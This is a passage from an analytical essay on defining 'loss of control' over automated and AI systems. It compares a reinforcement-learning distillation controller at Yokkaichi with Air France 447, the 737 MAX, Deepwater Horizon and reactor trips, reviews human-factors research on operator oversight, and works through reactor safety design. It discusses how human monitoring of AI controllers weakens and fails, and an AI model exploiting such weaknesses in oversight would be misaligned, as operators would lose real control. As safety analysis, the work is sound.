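|---|---|---|
| The controller overheats a batch, and the trip shuts off the steam | Spoiled product, $10,000 | One minute, automatic |
| The tank boils over before the trip acts | Two deaths, $30 million | One minute, automatic |
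| A reaction runs away and the emergency cooling fails | No deaths, $80 million | Three days, with fire crews from outside the plant |

The second event is a problem for the whole view. The plant regained a safe state within a minute, but two people died, which cannot be reversed. If "hard to reverse" refers to the harm, every fatal accident qualifies, and for those accidents the view is nearly the same as the process view. If it refers to control, as it does in the International AI Safety Report, an accident can kill people and still not count because control was regained quickly. Supporters of the view could accept the second reading and record deaths on a separate severity scale, but they would then need a different word for what happened to the tank.

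Measured this way, persistence also comes close to the intervention view, because nobody can intervene in time if regaining a safe state takes longer than the time left before harm. But the intervention view covers only whether people met the deadline, while persistence also measures how late they were. Emergency planners need to know this because, if a plant might be out of control for three days, they need an agreement with the fire brigade and temporary housing for nearby residents.

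It also matters when recovery counts as complete. Gruetzemacher argues that people should remove the threat before they relax containment, since otherwise they only restore the conditions that led to the incident. Likewise, if the operators reset a trip without finding the stuck thermometer, the tank will start to overheat again. The steam may be off within a minute, but if the engineers need two weeks to find the fault, the tank will be safe but unusable for those two weeks.

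## Does safe operation that nobody understands count? Cases that divide the definitions

The four views are easier to compare using real plants and aircraft than invented examples, which can be made to suit a definition. The hardest case is a distillation column in Japan. A learned controller has reportedly run the column for years without trouble, although the controller moves the valves in ways that surprised the operators.

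### The column at Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. It is in a Yokkaichi plant that JSR once owned and ENEOS Materials now owns. Two valves keep the liquid at the right level and use waste heat to save steam. A sudden rain shower can upset the balance. Conventional controllers couldn't cope with that, so operators used to adjust the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

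The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and JSR announced that a learned controller had done this job for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). At the old rate, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that period. Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score for the results.

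The program learned by trial and error on a simulator. Engineers checked its behaviour against past operating data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored account of a 2026 talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura, reports that operators then spent six months reviewing the AI's proposals and typing the ones they accepted into the control system themselves. If the model's behaviour was hard to explain, or its energy saving was unclear, the team trained it further.

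The AI moved the valves directly only after that. Sakura's principle was that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed in service, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional control.

ENEOS formally adopted the controller in 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control and stayed stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C over the year. By Sakura's account, it has now run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. Yokogawa (2025) has since installed several coordinated agents that use the same algorithm to control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In the first results, steam use fell by 10 to 15%, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

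Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits, but in its *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's own staff say the AI sometimes makes valve movements that people would never think of. During the 35 days, nervous operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop it. The run finished without a manual takeover, so evidently nobody stopped it. The calls suggest that the operators had a way to stop the AI but couldn't tell an unusual good move from a fault. They have since become comfortable with the AI, and say that people can learn from watching it.

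The column was under control throughout on the process view, and also on the intervention view, provided the operators were free to use the switch. There was also nothing to reverse. But on the third view in its simplest form, control was lost for 35 days, and perhaps for the four years since, because nobody at the panel could explain the valve movements. A milder form requires people to know the column's present state, the controller's purpose and the limits of its competence. The operators knew the first two, and the engineers had at least investigated the third.

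### Air France 447

The crew of Air France 447, by contrast, had full authority and working controls but misread what the aircraft was doing.

On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic with 228 people on board when its airspeed readings failed, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, the autopilot disconnected and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely, and it hit the sea about three and a half minutes later.

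The control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded and the engines always responded. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA concluded that the crew "never understood that they were stalling".

The design of the stall warning made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the air, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

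This crew lost control under the intervention view only if the time to notice and decide counts, as with the operator asleep beside a working stop switch. The third view explains the accident more directly, because a lack of understanding helped to cause it.

But a lack of understanding doesn't always end this way. The BEA also compared reports from 17 similar events. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse, rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and in many cases thought the stall warning was inconsistent. Some dealt with pitch and thrust before anything else, which a pilot can do without diagnosing the problem. The confusion on Air France 447 was so dangerous because it came with control inputs that put the aircraft into a stall and kept it there.

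The lack of understanding also began long before the flight. Neither copilot had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure or manual flying at high altitude. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge on "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". Both companies plan to appeal, according to RTTNews' *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026). The ruling concerns criminal responsibility, not when control was lost, but it fits Leveson's model, in which managers and manufacturers are also controllers.

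### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Lion Air 610 didn't know that their Boeing 737 MAX had a controller called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes Indonesian investigators as saying that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". MCAS relied on a single sensor and forced the nose down when that sensor gave a false reading. The aircraft crashed about 13 minutes after take-off on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a summary from the Australian investigators who assisted.

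Ignorance of MCAS was one of several causes. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* (2019), a summary of the final report, reports nine contributing findings, including a miscalibrated sensor and poor teamwork in the cockpit. The day before the crash, another crew who also didn't know about MCAS met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting the power to the stabiliser motor.

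Months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed with 157 people on board. The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* reports that pilots on both aircraft struggled against MCAS, and that the second crash led to the grounding of the whole fleet. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the second crash, so knowing that it existed wasn't enough to save the aircraft.

MCAS did have approval in advance, since Boeing's engineers had designed it and the US regulator had certified the aircraft, although the Indonesian investigators judged both the design and the certification inadequate. Nobody had asked the pilots to approve it. In its bare form, the third view therefore implies that every earlier 737 MAX flight whose pilots didn't know about MCAS was out of control, including thousands that landed without incident. Few people would accept that, but it would be just as odd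 to say nothing was wrong with those flights.

The Yokkaichi operators were much better placed than these pilots. They couldn't always explain what the AI did, but they knew it was there, which valves it moved and how to turn it off.

### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave a well in the Gulf of Mexico. Before they removed the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil and gas, they had to check that the well was sealed. They lowered the pressure inside it to see whether anything would flow in. Pressure built up in the drill pipe, a sign of a leak, but the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation and agreed that the well had passed the test.

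They then began to replace the mud with lighter seawater. Less than two hours after the test, gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed for closing the well in an emergency, failed to seal it. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

BP's engineers had planned the work, the federal regulator had approved the plan for leaving the well, and the people on the rig had agreed on the test result. But they had all assented to removing the mud from a sealed well, and this well was leaking, so their assent did nothing to prevent the loss.

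This is a loss of control on all four views, but they differ on when it happened. On the third view, control was lost when the crew misread the test, while the problem could still be fixed. On the process view, it was lost when oil and gas began to flow into the well, and on the intervention view, once nobody could close the well in time. On the fourth view, the term applies because the blowout preventer failed and the well then flowed for weeks. The accident also cost tens of billions of dollars, far above the $1.4 billion line on Apollo's scale. The later times are easier to establish, but only the first would have been useful as a warning.

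### A reactor trip nobody requested

The last case is a type of event, not a particular accident. Suppose a nuclear reactor is at full power when a storm cuts the electricity to its coolant pumps. Sensors detect the falling flow, and the protection system releases the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Emergency generators start to power the cooling that the fuel still needs. The operators find out from the alarms, after the rods have started to fall.

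Waiting for an operator's approval could have let the fuel overheat, so safe operation here depends on a machine that acts without it. As with the tank's trip, the usual defence is that people approved the design in advance.

MCAS also acted without pilots' confirmation and had been approved in advance, so advance approval can't explain why a reactor trip is acceptable. The important differences are practical. Operators know about the trip and train for it. Reactor protection systems typically compare several sensors and act when at least two agree, whereas MCAS relied on one. The trip also puts the reactor in a state that operators can maintain as long as the cooling works, while repeatedly lowering an aircraft's nose doesn't bring it to a safe state.

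A trip can still do harm elsewhere. If a faulty instrument shuts down a healthy reactor, the reactor is safe, but the grid loses a large generator. A plant's protection can then contribute to a loss of control of the grid, as happened in the Iberian blackout.

### Loss of control and vulnerability to it

The 737 MAX flights that landed safely need a term of their own. A *loss of control* happens at a particular time, while a *vulnerability* is a lasting condition that would let it happen. The practical test is whether something else has to go wrong first:

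- **Loss of control.** The process is outside its safe limits, or will leave them without any further fault, and nothing will bring it back in time.
- **Vulnerability.** The process is still under control, but a credible further fault or unusual event would lead to a loss, because the protection against it is missing or doesn't work.

A vulnerability is *hidden* if the people who are supposed to deal with it don't know about it.

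The tank whose steam valve had jammed open at 61 °C was out of control on this test, because it would pass 90 °C with no further fault. The tank whose controller, alarm and trip all relied on one thermometer stuck at 60 °C was only vulnerable, because it would go out of control only if the inflow also changed. The 737 MAX's vulnerability was hidden from its pilots on every early flight, and it became a loss of control when the sensor gave a false reading and the crew couldn't recover. The Air France copilots' lack of training was also a vulnerability until the probes iced up.

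The test depends on what counts as going wrong. If a controller can't handle cold river water and the factory draws river water every January, it would be misleading to say in December that the tank is under control but vulnerable. Engineers therefore have to account for the full range of normal conditions, including winter, before they decide what counts as a fault.

The Yokkaichi column could be a loss of control, a vulnerability or neither, and each answer has a reasonable argument behind it.

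The best argument for calling it a loss of control rests on the phone calls. If operators can't tell a good valve movement from a faulty one, they have to guess when to use the off switch or wait until the column itself starts to go wrong. This is close to Wiener's worry that people's criticism comes too late. But the same argument would apply to the experienced operators whose judgement the valves used to depend on. Engineers had tried to automate that judgement without success, and presumably nobody could fully explain the operators' decisions either, yet nobody thought the column was out of control when they ran it.

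The best argument for **neither** is that people knew everything they needed to know for safety. They knew which valves the AI could move and how far, they had checked its proposals for six months, and they kept interlocks that work whether or not anyone understands the AI. The reactor trip shows that safe operation doesn't require anyone to approve each action. On this argument, the valve movements are surprising only in the way a strong chess player's moves are.

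The strongest argument for a **hidden vulnerability** concerns the plan for what to do if the AI fails. The plant's staff say they can simply stop it and return to normal operation, which used to mean adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, day and night. JSR and ENEOS cited the loss of experienced staff as one reason automation was attractive, and after four years even those who remain will have had little practice. The AI could weaken the manual fallback every year without producing a single bad batch.

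It is also unclear which model people approved. In 2023 Yokogawa reported that the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown. It later described a new version that started in April 2022, also after a shutdown. The statements may refer to different shutdowns, but even then, approval of one version is only partial evidence about the next.

This seems best described as a vulnerability, though probably a modest one. With the interlocks in service, a failure of both the AI and the manual fallback would be more likely to stop production than to hurt anyone. The vulnerability is hidden if ENEOS doesn't test the fallback, and the published accounts mention no such drills.

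### How far the cases can be trusted

Investigators write long reports about crashes and very few about uneventful flights. Someone who reads only accident reports will find a lack of understanding in nearly every case and may overestimate how often it leads to disaster. BEA's 17 similar events help correct this because they show other crews who were also confused, but they include only events that somebody reported.

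The evidence from Yokkaichi is biased in the other direction. Nearly all of it comes from the vendor and its customer, and companies seldom announce AI projects they abandoned. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa vice president said the company had checked the model against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability. According to Yokogawa, one of its managers and the JSR manager involved in the project had served on the committee that wrote those guidelines. The check was therefore not independent, though they were probably well qualified to apply the guidelines.

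Even if every statement is accurate, a good record proves less than it seems to. If failures happen at random and at a constant rate, then a period of length T without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about 3/T:

- After 35 days, the AI could still fail about once every 12 days.
- After four years, it could still fail about once every 16 months.

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But four good years alone could not show that the AI was safe enough to be the only protection against a serious accident. ENEOS's decision to keep the other safeguards is better evidence of safety than the four-year record.

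### The verdicts

The table uses the more careful form of each view and notes where a simpler form gives a different answer. In the last column, "hard to reverse" means that control is hard to regain, so deaths alone don't determine the verdict.

| Case | Process outside its safe limits? | Nobody able to intervene in time? | Understanding or assent missing? | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
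| Yokkaichi column | No. The reported level and product quality stayed within bounds | No. Operators could stop the AI, and the interlocks stayed in service | Mostly no. People knew its purpose and had approved it. Yes if they must be able to explain each valve movement | No. The plant could return to conventional control |
| Air France 447 | Yes, within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting | Yes, because the crew didn't recognise the stall in time. No if working controls are enough | Yes. The crew never understood that they were stalling | Only near the end, when too little height was left to recover |
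| Boeing 737 MAX (Lion Air) | Yes, when MCAS forced the aircraft into its final descent | Yes, because the crew didn't find the remedy in time. No if a working cut-off switch is enough | Yes. The pilots had not heard of MCAS. In the bare form, this includes earlier flights that landed safely | Only near the end. The previous crew had regained control with a switch |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes, when oil and gas flowed into the well | Yes, when nobody could close the well in time | Understanding was missing. Assent was not | Yes. The well flowed for 87 days |
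| Automatic reactor trip | No. The trip kept the reactor within its limits | No. The protection system intervened | No, because people approved and understood the trip in advance. Yes if each action needs approval | No. Operators can restart the reactor once they have dealt with the cause |

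## Can people supply the understanding and assent that the definition demands?

Operators at Yokkaichi spent six months checking an AI's proposals before the AI controlled any valves directly, and they already knew the column from running it by hand. Few supervisors of automated systems have that much time or practice. If people control only what they understand and have agreed to, operators need to maintain that understanding and think before agreeing, shift after shift. Psychologists were studying whether people can do this long before neural networks controlled valves.

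### How automation wears away the skills it depends on

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on process plants with some examples from cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The rest is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

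Taking over is partly a manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. The skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether the plant is behaving oddly because of the fault or because of their own last adjustment.

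Knowledge of the plant fades too, and classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace it. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. In manual plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time.

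Bainbridge cited experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people can keep monitoring a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Having operators fill in a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If scale builds up on the heated tank's steam coil, the controller opens the valve a little further each week and the display still reads 60 °C. The operators may notice only when the valve is fully open.

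Bainbridge's point about checking decisions matters most for assent. A company installs a computer because it can make some decision faster than people and with more information, then asks a person to check that decision. The person can't check it in real time and can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that if people must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient. With a learned controller, that could mean giving up part of the steam saving the company bought it for.

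The paper argues from other people's experiments and contains few figures. It predicts the direction in which skill and attention will change, but not how much or how soon.

### Pilots who approved conflicting plans

Olson and Sarter tested assent directly in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001). Under management by consent, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the automation needs a person's approval to act. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances, which authorise a particular route, height or speed.

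Every descent contained a conflict. In some, the clearance set incompatible requirements, as when an aircraft can't reach both the required height and speed by the same point. In others, the automated flight systems were going to carry out the clearance inappropriately.

The pilots often missed the conflict, especially when they were short of time, so they failed to reject the plan or step in. They did worst when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance, probably because a pilot can find a contradictory instruction by reading it carefully but has to predict what the computer will do next to find a bad implementation. Approving a learned controller's set points also requires predicting what the controller will do. Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999) noted that earlier research had not examined this difference between conflicts.

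The participants were qualified pilots doing a version of their normal job, so lack of training is unlikely to explain the result. On a real flight, a colleague or the air traffic controller might catch what one pilot missed. But pilots on real flights don't meet a conflict on every descent, and people who have just found two or three problems presumably look harder for the next one.

A supervisor who has only a veto must also decide when to use it. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, describes an experiment in which controllers, pilots and dispatchers learned the rules of a proposed air traffic system. Aircraft would have more freedom to choose their own paths, and the controller would handle only the exceptions. Early on, the controller has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for more may leave no time to fix the problem.

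People can also respond badly when the automation works against them. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes an experiment at the French aerospace institute ISAE in which a conflict with the automation led operators to persist in what they were doing (perseveration) and fix their attention on one thing (attentional tunnelling). An operator in that state may understand very little despite working hard.

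### Seconds to take over a car

Researchers have measured control transfer in detail for automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from a warning, or from the critical event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average over 520 results, each itself an average, was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels about 82 metres. The results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

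The table gives the average effect of several conditions within the same study. The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning come from five or fewer studies each.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Looking at a hands-free screen or text | 0.29 s slower |
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 s slower |
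| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual one alone | 1.41 s faster |

Drivers given more time took longer, so these figures partly reflect how fast people chose to act. The slowest result came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave them no reason to rush.

If a designer allowed only the average time, a large minority of drivers would not have enough. Drivers' times also vary more when the average is longer. In the countdown experiment, a driver one standard deviation slower than average took about 29 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have been much slower than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier reviews that put the necessary allowance well above 2.72 seconds. According to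 one, a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds; according to the other, 10 seconds seemed adequate.

Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. The participants knew they were in a driving experiment, and a second takeover was a full second faster than the first. Real drivers might go months without a takeover, so they may well be slower than these averages.

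The main limitation of the third view is that the studies measured how soon drivers acted, not whether they understood the situation. On Air France 447, the pilot at the controls responded promptly, but his response put the aircraft into a stall.

### Watching something that almost never fails

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published a test of how well people monitor automation. Volunteers did two manual tasks on a computer while an automated system monitored a set of gauges. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. When the gauges were their only task, volunteers noticed failures well whether or not the system's reliability varied.

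People can monitor a machine, at least for the length of an experiment. But they seem to stop checking it once it looks steady and they have something else to do. Operators with several hundred feedback loops normally work under those conditions.

This is one form of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. The EU's AI Act requires that supervisors of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this tendency. Relying too little on the machine also causes problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes a trade-off between automation bias and people doing everything themselves. Bainbridge cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

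### How many alarms a person can handle

An alarm requires the operator to make a decision, and the process industries have tried to quantify how many such decisions one person can handle. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, compiles limits from the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart and the British guide EEMUA 191.

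| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| New alarms in ten minutes, plant running steadily | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

The first target assumes that an operator needs about 10 minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process start to recover. A flood starts when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes, and ends when the rate falls below 5 in 10 minutes. ISA accepts a peak of 10 alarms, and EEMUA accepts 20. A plant that meets the 1% target could still spend 88 hours a year in flood.

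According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, the standards treat 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. The magazine also reports that the suggested targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them. This makes them sensible working rules rather than measured limits of human ability. Another article in the magazine says that people may keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple.

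Some plants have far exceeded these figures. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of Esso investigators counting 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes.

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. An electrical storm had started the trouble about five hours earlier, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. HSE's investigation found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. Split evenly, that was 125 each every ten minutes, more than twelve times ISA's peak limit. They could silence alarms at that rate, but they couldn't have thought about each one.

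The same limits give a rough idea of how many proposals a person can approve. Suppose a learned system proposes one new set point an hour for each tank, and a proper check takes as long as dealing with an alarm. Six tanks would fill the operator's hour. Twelve would reach the long-term maximum and leave no room for alarms. During an upset, alarms and proposals would arrive together, when the proposals were most likely to need careful checking.

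### AI advisers in a simulated control room

Researchers have recently tested whether AI can ease this load. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people run a simulated formaldehyde plant, in four groups of 23. The first group had no special aids. The second had an alarm system that filtered out non-critical alarms, the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, described the likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps for the situation.

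Each participant dealt with three faults. The first two affected the pressure in a storage tank. In the third, during an alarm flood, they had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes a field operator was expected to need to fix the cooling.

With the two simpler faults, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone, and performed better overall. In the flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms, but its outcomes were not significantly better. Filtering the alarms seemed to help more there, since the group with filtered alarms had a lower error rate than the group without aids (p = 0.034), although it set the cooling less accurately.

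These results call for some caution. The analysis covered 87 people, or about 22 in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the AI. It also made about 30 comparisons between each pair of groups, and one or two would look significant by luck alone. Most participants were chemical engineering students. More importantly for the third view, the participants were receiving advice, which is easier than deciding whether a learned controller has gone wrong.

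*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), by much of the same team, reported lower perceived workload and better situational awareness with AI support. That is encouraging, but an operator can feel less busy without catching more errors. Operators' habits may also change over months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments that follow people through repeated use of an algorithm, which would better reflect how operators work.

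Better displays can address only part of the problem. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* cites an argument that a supervisor is effective only with causal power (roughly, being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowing what is going on), self-control (being in a fit state to act) and fitting intentions (wanting the right thing). A good display helps mostly with epistemic access and does little for an exhausted operator.

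The information on the display also matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) works through an example in which air traffic controllers compare an AI's conflict alerts with flight strips (written records of each flight), physical instruments and reports from ground staff. The paper presents a framework, not an experiment, but the principle of checking an AI against other sources is sound. If the heated tank's thermometer sticks at 50 °C, a learned controller could output a clear explanation that it is opening the valve because the liquid is too cold. An operator with a second thermometer that the controller doesn't use could see at once that the explanation is wrong.

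### Crews that rescued the aircraft

People do save automated systems, as a different crew did with the Lion Air 737 MAX the day before it crashed. In October 2008, false sensor data led the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down twice off Western Australia. The sudden drops injured more than 100 people, but the pilots recovered each time and landed at Learmonth.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, argues that human factors specialists tend to treat human variability as a liability to remove or control. It calls variability an asset without which few of the field's usual solutions would work. Bainbridge made a related point. Procedures can't cover every possibility, so companies that train operators to follow instructions also count on them to use their own intelligence when the instructions don't cover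 a situation.

On this argument, laboratory studies understate what trained crews can do. Students in a simulator have no colleagues with 20 years' experience of the plant, and they face no serious consequences if the reactor overheats. This is a fair objection to Amazu and colleagues' experiment and to many of the driving studies. It applies less to Olson and Sarter's study, because their pilots were qualified on the aircraft. But experiments also overstate people's performance in one way, because participants expect something to go wrong within the hour.

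I think the rescues and the experiments are compatible because they tested different abilities. The Lion Air and Qantas crews felt the aircraft do something plainly wrong and could fall back on flying it by hand. The pilots Olson and Sarter tested had to find a mistake in a plan that looked normal, before anything had happened. People may be good at the first task but poor at the second, so even a company with excellent operators could get little protection from asking them to approve proposals.

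Even the first ability has to be maintained. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that isn't possible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should cover general strategies as well as particular responses. Plants where operators rarely have to step in may therefore need to spend the most on training them.

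### What an approval is worth

Suppose a learned controller proposes one set point an hour, or 8,760 a year, and an operator spends five minutes checking each. In the first year, one proposal in 100 is wrong and the operator catches 70% of the errors. After several improvements to the controller, one in 10,000 is wrong, and the operator, who almost never sees an error, catches 20%. The catch rates are invented, since none of the studies above gives one for this task.

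| | First year | After improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals a year | 88 | 0.9 |
| Errors the operator catches | 61 a year | One in about six years |
| Errors that get through a year | 26 | 0.7 |
| Hours of checking for each error caught | 12 | About 4,200 |

The plant is much safer after the improvement, even though the operator has become worse at checking. A less reliable controller would keep the operator alert, but the plant would be less safe overall. But the operator's approval now stops almost no errors, down from 61 a year. Engineers who gave the operator's check the same numerical credit in both years would badly overestimate the protection it provided in the second.

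Requiring approval can even do harm. If the operator also turns down one good proposal in 100, they will mistakenly refuse about 88 proposals a year while catching only one error in six. A mistaken refusal wastes a little steam if the proposal was meant to save steam, but it could destroy the reactor if the system was correctly demanding emergency cooling.

When time is short, there may be no real approval. An operator with three seconds can press a button but can't examine a plan. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within a few seconds must have a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process shouldn't be built.

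When a system is fast or busy, people are more likely to give informed approval in advance than for each action, because they can take weeks to decide and can test the controller first. Individual approval is worth keeping for decisions that come up a few times a month and allow an hour for thought, such as whether to let the controller run a product it has never handled. The person approving should also have readings that don't come from the controller and some recent practice at running the process without it.

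## Turning a definition into design limits: a chemical reactor worked through

Approval in advance works only if somebody writes down what it covers and what ends it. The other definitions of control must be made just as specific before an engineer can build from them. A single chemical reactor can show what the resulting requirements look like and where they conflict.

In this hypothetical reactor, pumps feed raw material into a vessel at 80 °C. The reaction is *exothermic* (it gives off heat), and water flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. A learned controller adjusts the water valve. The reaction speeds up as the mixture gets hotter, so if the cooling fails, the temperature rises faster and faster until the pressure bursts the vessel. All figures for this reactor are illustrative.

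| Time after the cooling stops | Temperature |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 80 °C |
| 2 minutes | 85 °C |
| 5 minutes | 100 °C |
| 6 minutes | 110 °C |
| 8 minutes | 130 °C, and the vessel bursts unless a relief device opens |

The process safety time is therefore 8 minutes.

### Setting the trip

On the process view, the main requirement is that the vessel never reaches 130 °C. The trip closes the feed and releases an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction. The inhibitor needs 2 minutes to mix, so the trip must act within 6 minutes of the cooling failure, before the temperature passes 110 °C. The designers set the trip at 100 °C, which leaves one minute for a slow thermometer or a sticky valve.

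That is a margin of 30 °C below the bursting point. The first 20 degrees of the rise take five minutes, but the last 30 take only three, so designers have to check a margin in minutes as well as in degrees.

IEC 61511 is the international standard for trips in process plants. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) requires designers to specify several things for each trip, including the safe state, the trip point, the response time, how often they expect it to be needed, how often it will be tested, and how many false trips a year are acceptable. The normal control system must also be separate enough that it can't compromise the trip, so the learned controller may read the trip's data but must not be able to change its settings.

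To test this, engineers could force the learned controller to hold the water valve shut, feed a rising signal into the trip's thermometer input, and time the trip's valves. They would then repeat the test with the controller's computer switched off. (A hazard analysis such as STPA would suggest other unsafe commands to try.)

### Layer-of-protection arithmetic

Engineers work out how reliable the trip must be with *layer-of-protection analysis*. They estimate how often something will start the accident, then multiply by the chance that each layer of protection fails:

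bursts per year = cooling failures per year × chance the operator fails × chance the trip fails × chance the relief device fails

Suppose the cooling fails 0.1 times a year and the relief device fails 1 time in 100. The company will accept one burst in 100,000 years. With only the relief device, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, which is 100 times too often. The operator and the trip together may therefore fail only 1 time in 100.

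If the operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, the design can allow the trip to fail 1 time in 10 as well. Without counting on the operator to respond, the design can allow the trip to fail only 1 time in 100.

Now suppose the learned controller also causes cooling failures, for example by closing the water valve in weather its training didn't cover, raising the total to 0.5 a year. Without credit for the operator, the trip may fail at most once in 500 demands.

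| Case | Cooling failures a year | Credit for the operator | Trip may fail | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | Fails 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 10 | Just short of level 1 |
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | None | 1 time in 100 | Strict end of level 1 |
| Learned controller | 0.5 | None | 1 time in 500 | Level 2 |

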